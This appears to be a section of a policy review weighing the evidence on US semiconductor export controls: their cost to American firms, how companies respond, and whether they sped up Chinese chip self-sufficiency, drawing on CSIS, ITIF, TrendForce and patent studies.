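Evidence on research is more reassuring, though it is also from 2024. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no measurable harm to American companies' innovation, based on indicators such as research spending. It covered only thirty firms, too few to detect a modest effect.

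ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) is much more pessimistic, but it models a future in which American chip companies lose the whole Chinese market. They would initially lose $77 billion in sales and cut research spending by 24 per cent, or about $14 billion. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion in sales, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion and Chinese ones $9 billion (Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*). The actual controls cover far fewer products, so these numbers are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

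CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* argues that the long-run harm from the controls depends on whether foreign competitors pick up the lost sales and use the money to catch up, not on the size of the lost sales. By that standard, the controls have hurt American toolmakers more than Nvidia, because Tokyo Electron competes with the toolmakers for Chinese customers, while no allied company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's chips.

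Nearly half of the 175 companies in a 2026 US-China Business Council survey said that American export controls and sanctions had affected them (Seth, *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds*). The survey had no comparison group, and being affected could mean losing one order or an entire Chinese business. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so the number of exporters exposed to them has probably grown.

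### How companies say they respond

In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025) studied what executives and analysts say, because sales figures cannot show what a company would have done without a threat. They collected 359,297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives answer investors' questions, and 131,242 J.P. Morgan reports on single companies. A language model picked out about 30,000 documents that discussed tariffs, sanctions or export controls, then sorted each company's response into ten types, such as raising prices or leaving a market. A second model gave similar results.

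Companies were more likely to leave a market in response to export controls or financial sanctions than in response to tariffs, which more often led them to change their prices or suppliers. This is unsurprising because a tariff makes a sale more expensive, while a control may forbid it. Chinese companies were much more likely than American or European ones to say they were expanding in response to pressure. Companies generally reacted more to measures in force than to threatened ones.

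The economists compared companies under different kinds of pressure, without a control group of companies that faced none. Some of the differences shrank once they adjusted for country, industry and date. Mentions of export controls also peaked after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the results cover companies leaving Russia as well as chipmakers losing Chinese customers. The results still suggest that export controls end business relationships more often than tariffs do, and a lost customer may not come back when the rule changes.

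### Have the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Huang and many other critics say the controls have pushed China into making its own chips sooner. Growth in Chinese chipmaking since 2022 cannot prove this, because the government had already been financing the industry for years through its chip fund.

The claim would have better support if Chinese production had grown faster than before 2022, and faster in controlled products than in similar ones that China could still import. Customers would also have to choose Chinese products when they could legally buy foreign ones. Evidence against the claim would be that production of uncontrolled products had grown just as quickly, or that the controls had held back Chinese output more than they had raised demand for it.

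Market share is the most quoted evidence. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45 per cent in 2025, and their shipments to rise by about 83 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. On these figures, the whole market will shrink. For every 100 chips sold in China in 2025, 45 were Chinese. An 83 per cent rise would bring that to about 82 in 2026, and if 82 is 90 per cent of the market, the total is only about 91. Much of the rise in share therefore comes from Nvidia losing its sales. The Chinese government caused much of that loss by blocking the H200 and promoting domestic chips. In December 2025, before those measures, TrendForce had expected a Chinese share of only about 50 per cent.

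A comparison with uncontrolled products doesn't support the critics much either. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes a major shift towards Chinese suppliers to the controls, though it acknowledges that comprehensive data are lacking. But it finds the shift clearest in older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly don't cover. Chinese capacity for those chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, a period that mostly preceded the controls. Fear of future restrictions may have persuaded some buyers to switch early, but subsidies and low prices would explain the pattern just as well.

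Studies of patents give mixed results:

- A study of controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019, which CEPA describes, found that affected Chinese companies produced "more high-quality innovations". This is the most direct support for the critics, but it predates the chip controls, and Chinese companies could replace many of those older products more easily than an EUV machine.
- *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent applications in restricted fields with those in unrestricted ones. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent relative to the unrestricted fields, depending on the statistical method. Applications by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. Americans were therefore disclosing less in China, but Chinese invention at home neither collapsed nor clearly sped up.
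- *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matched the scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to research papers from around the world. As its title says, it finds that Chinese inventors rely increasingly on Chinese science. But an inventor can rely entirely on Chinese research and still need a Dutch machine to make the product.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) notes that there is even less research on the finances of the targeted companies.

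The critics' strongest evidence is the steep rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market. The evidence on accelerators supports the controls. CFR calculates that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's production. China is making more accelerators every year but still falling further behind Nvidia's output, largely because SMIC cannot buy the best chipmaking machines.

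Controls on accelerators give Huawei more customers, but controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make for them. The data show that the controls changed what Chinese companies buy. They do not support the critics' claim that China will be able to do without foreign suppliers sooner, and for the most advanced chips the controls on machines have probably delayed this. The critics would be much more likely to be right if the United States and its allies relaxed the controls on machines while still withholding accelerators.
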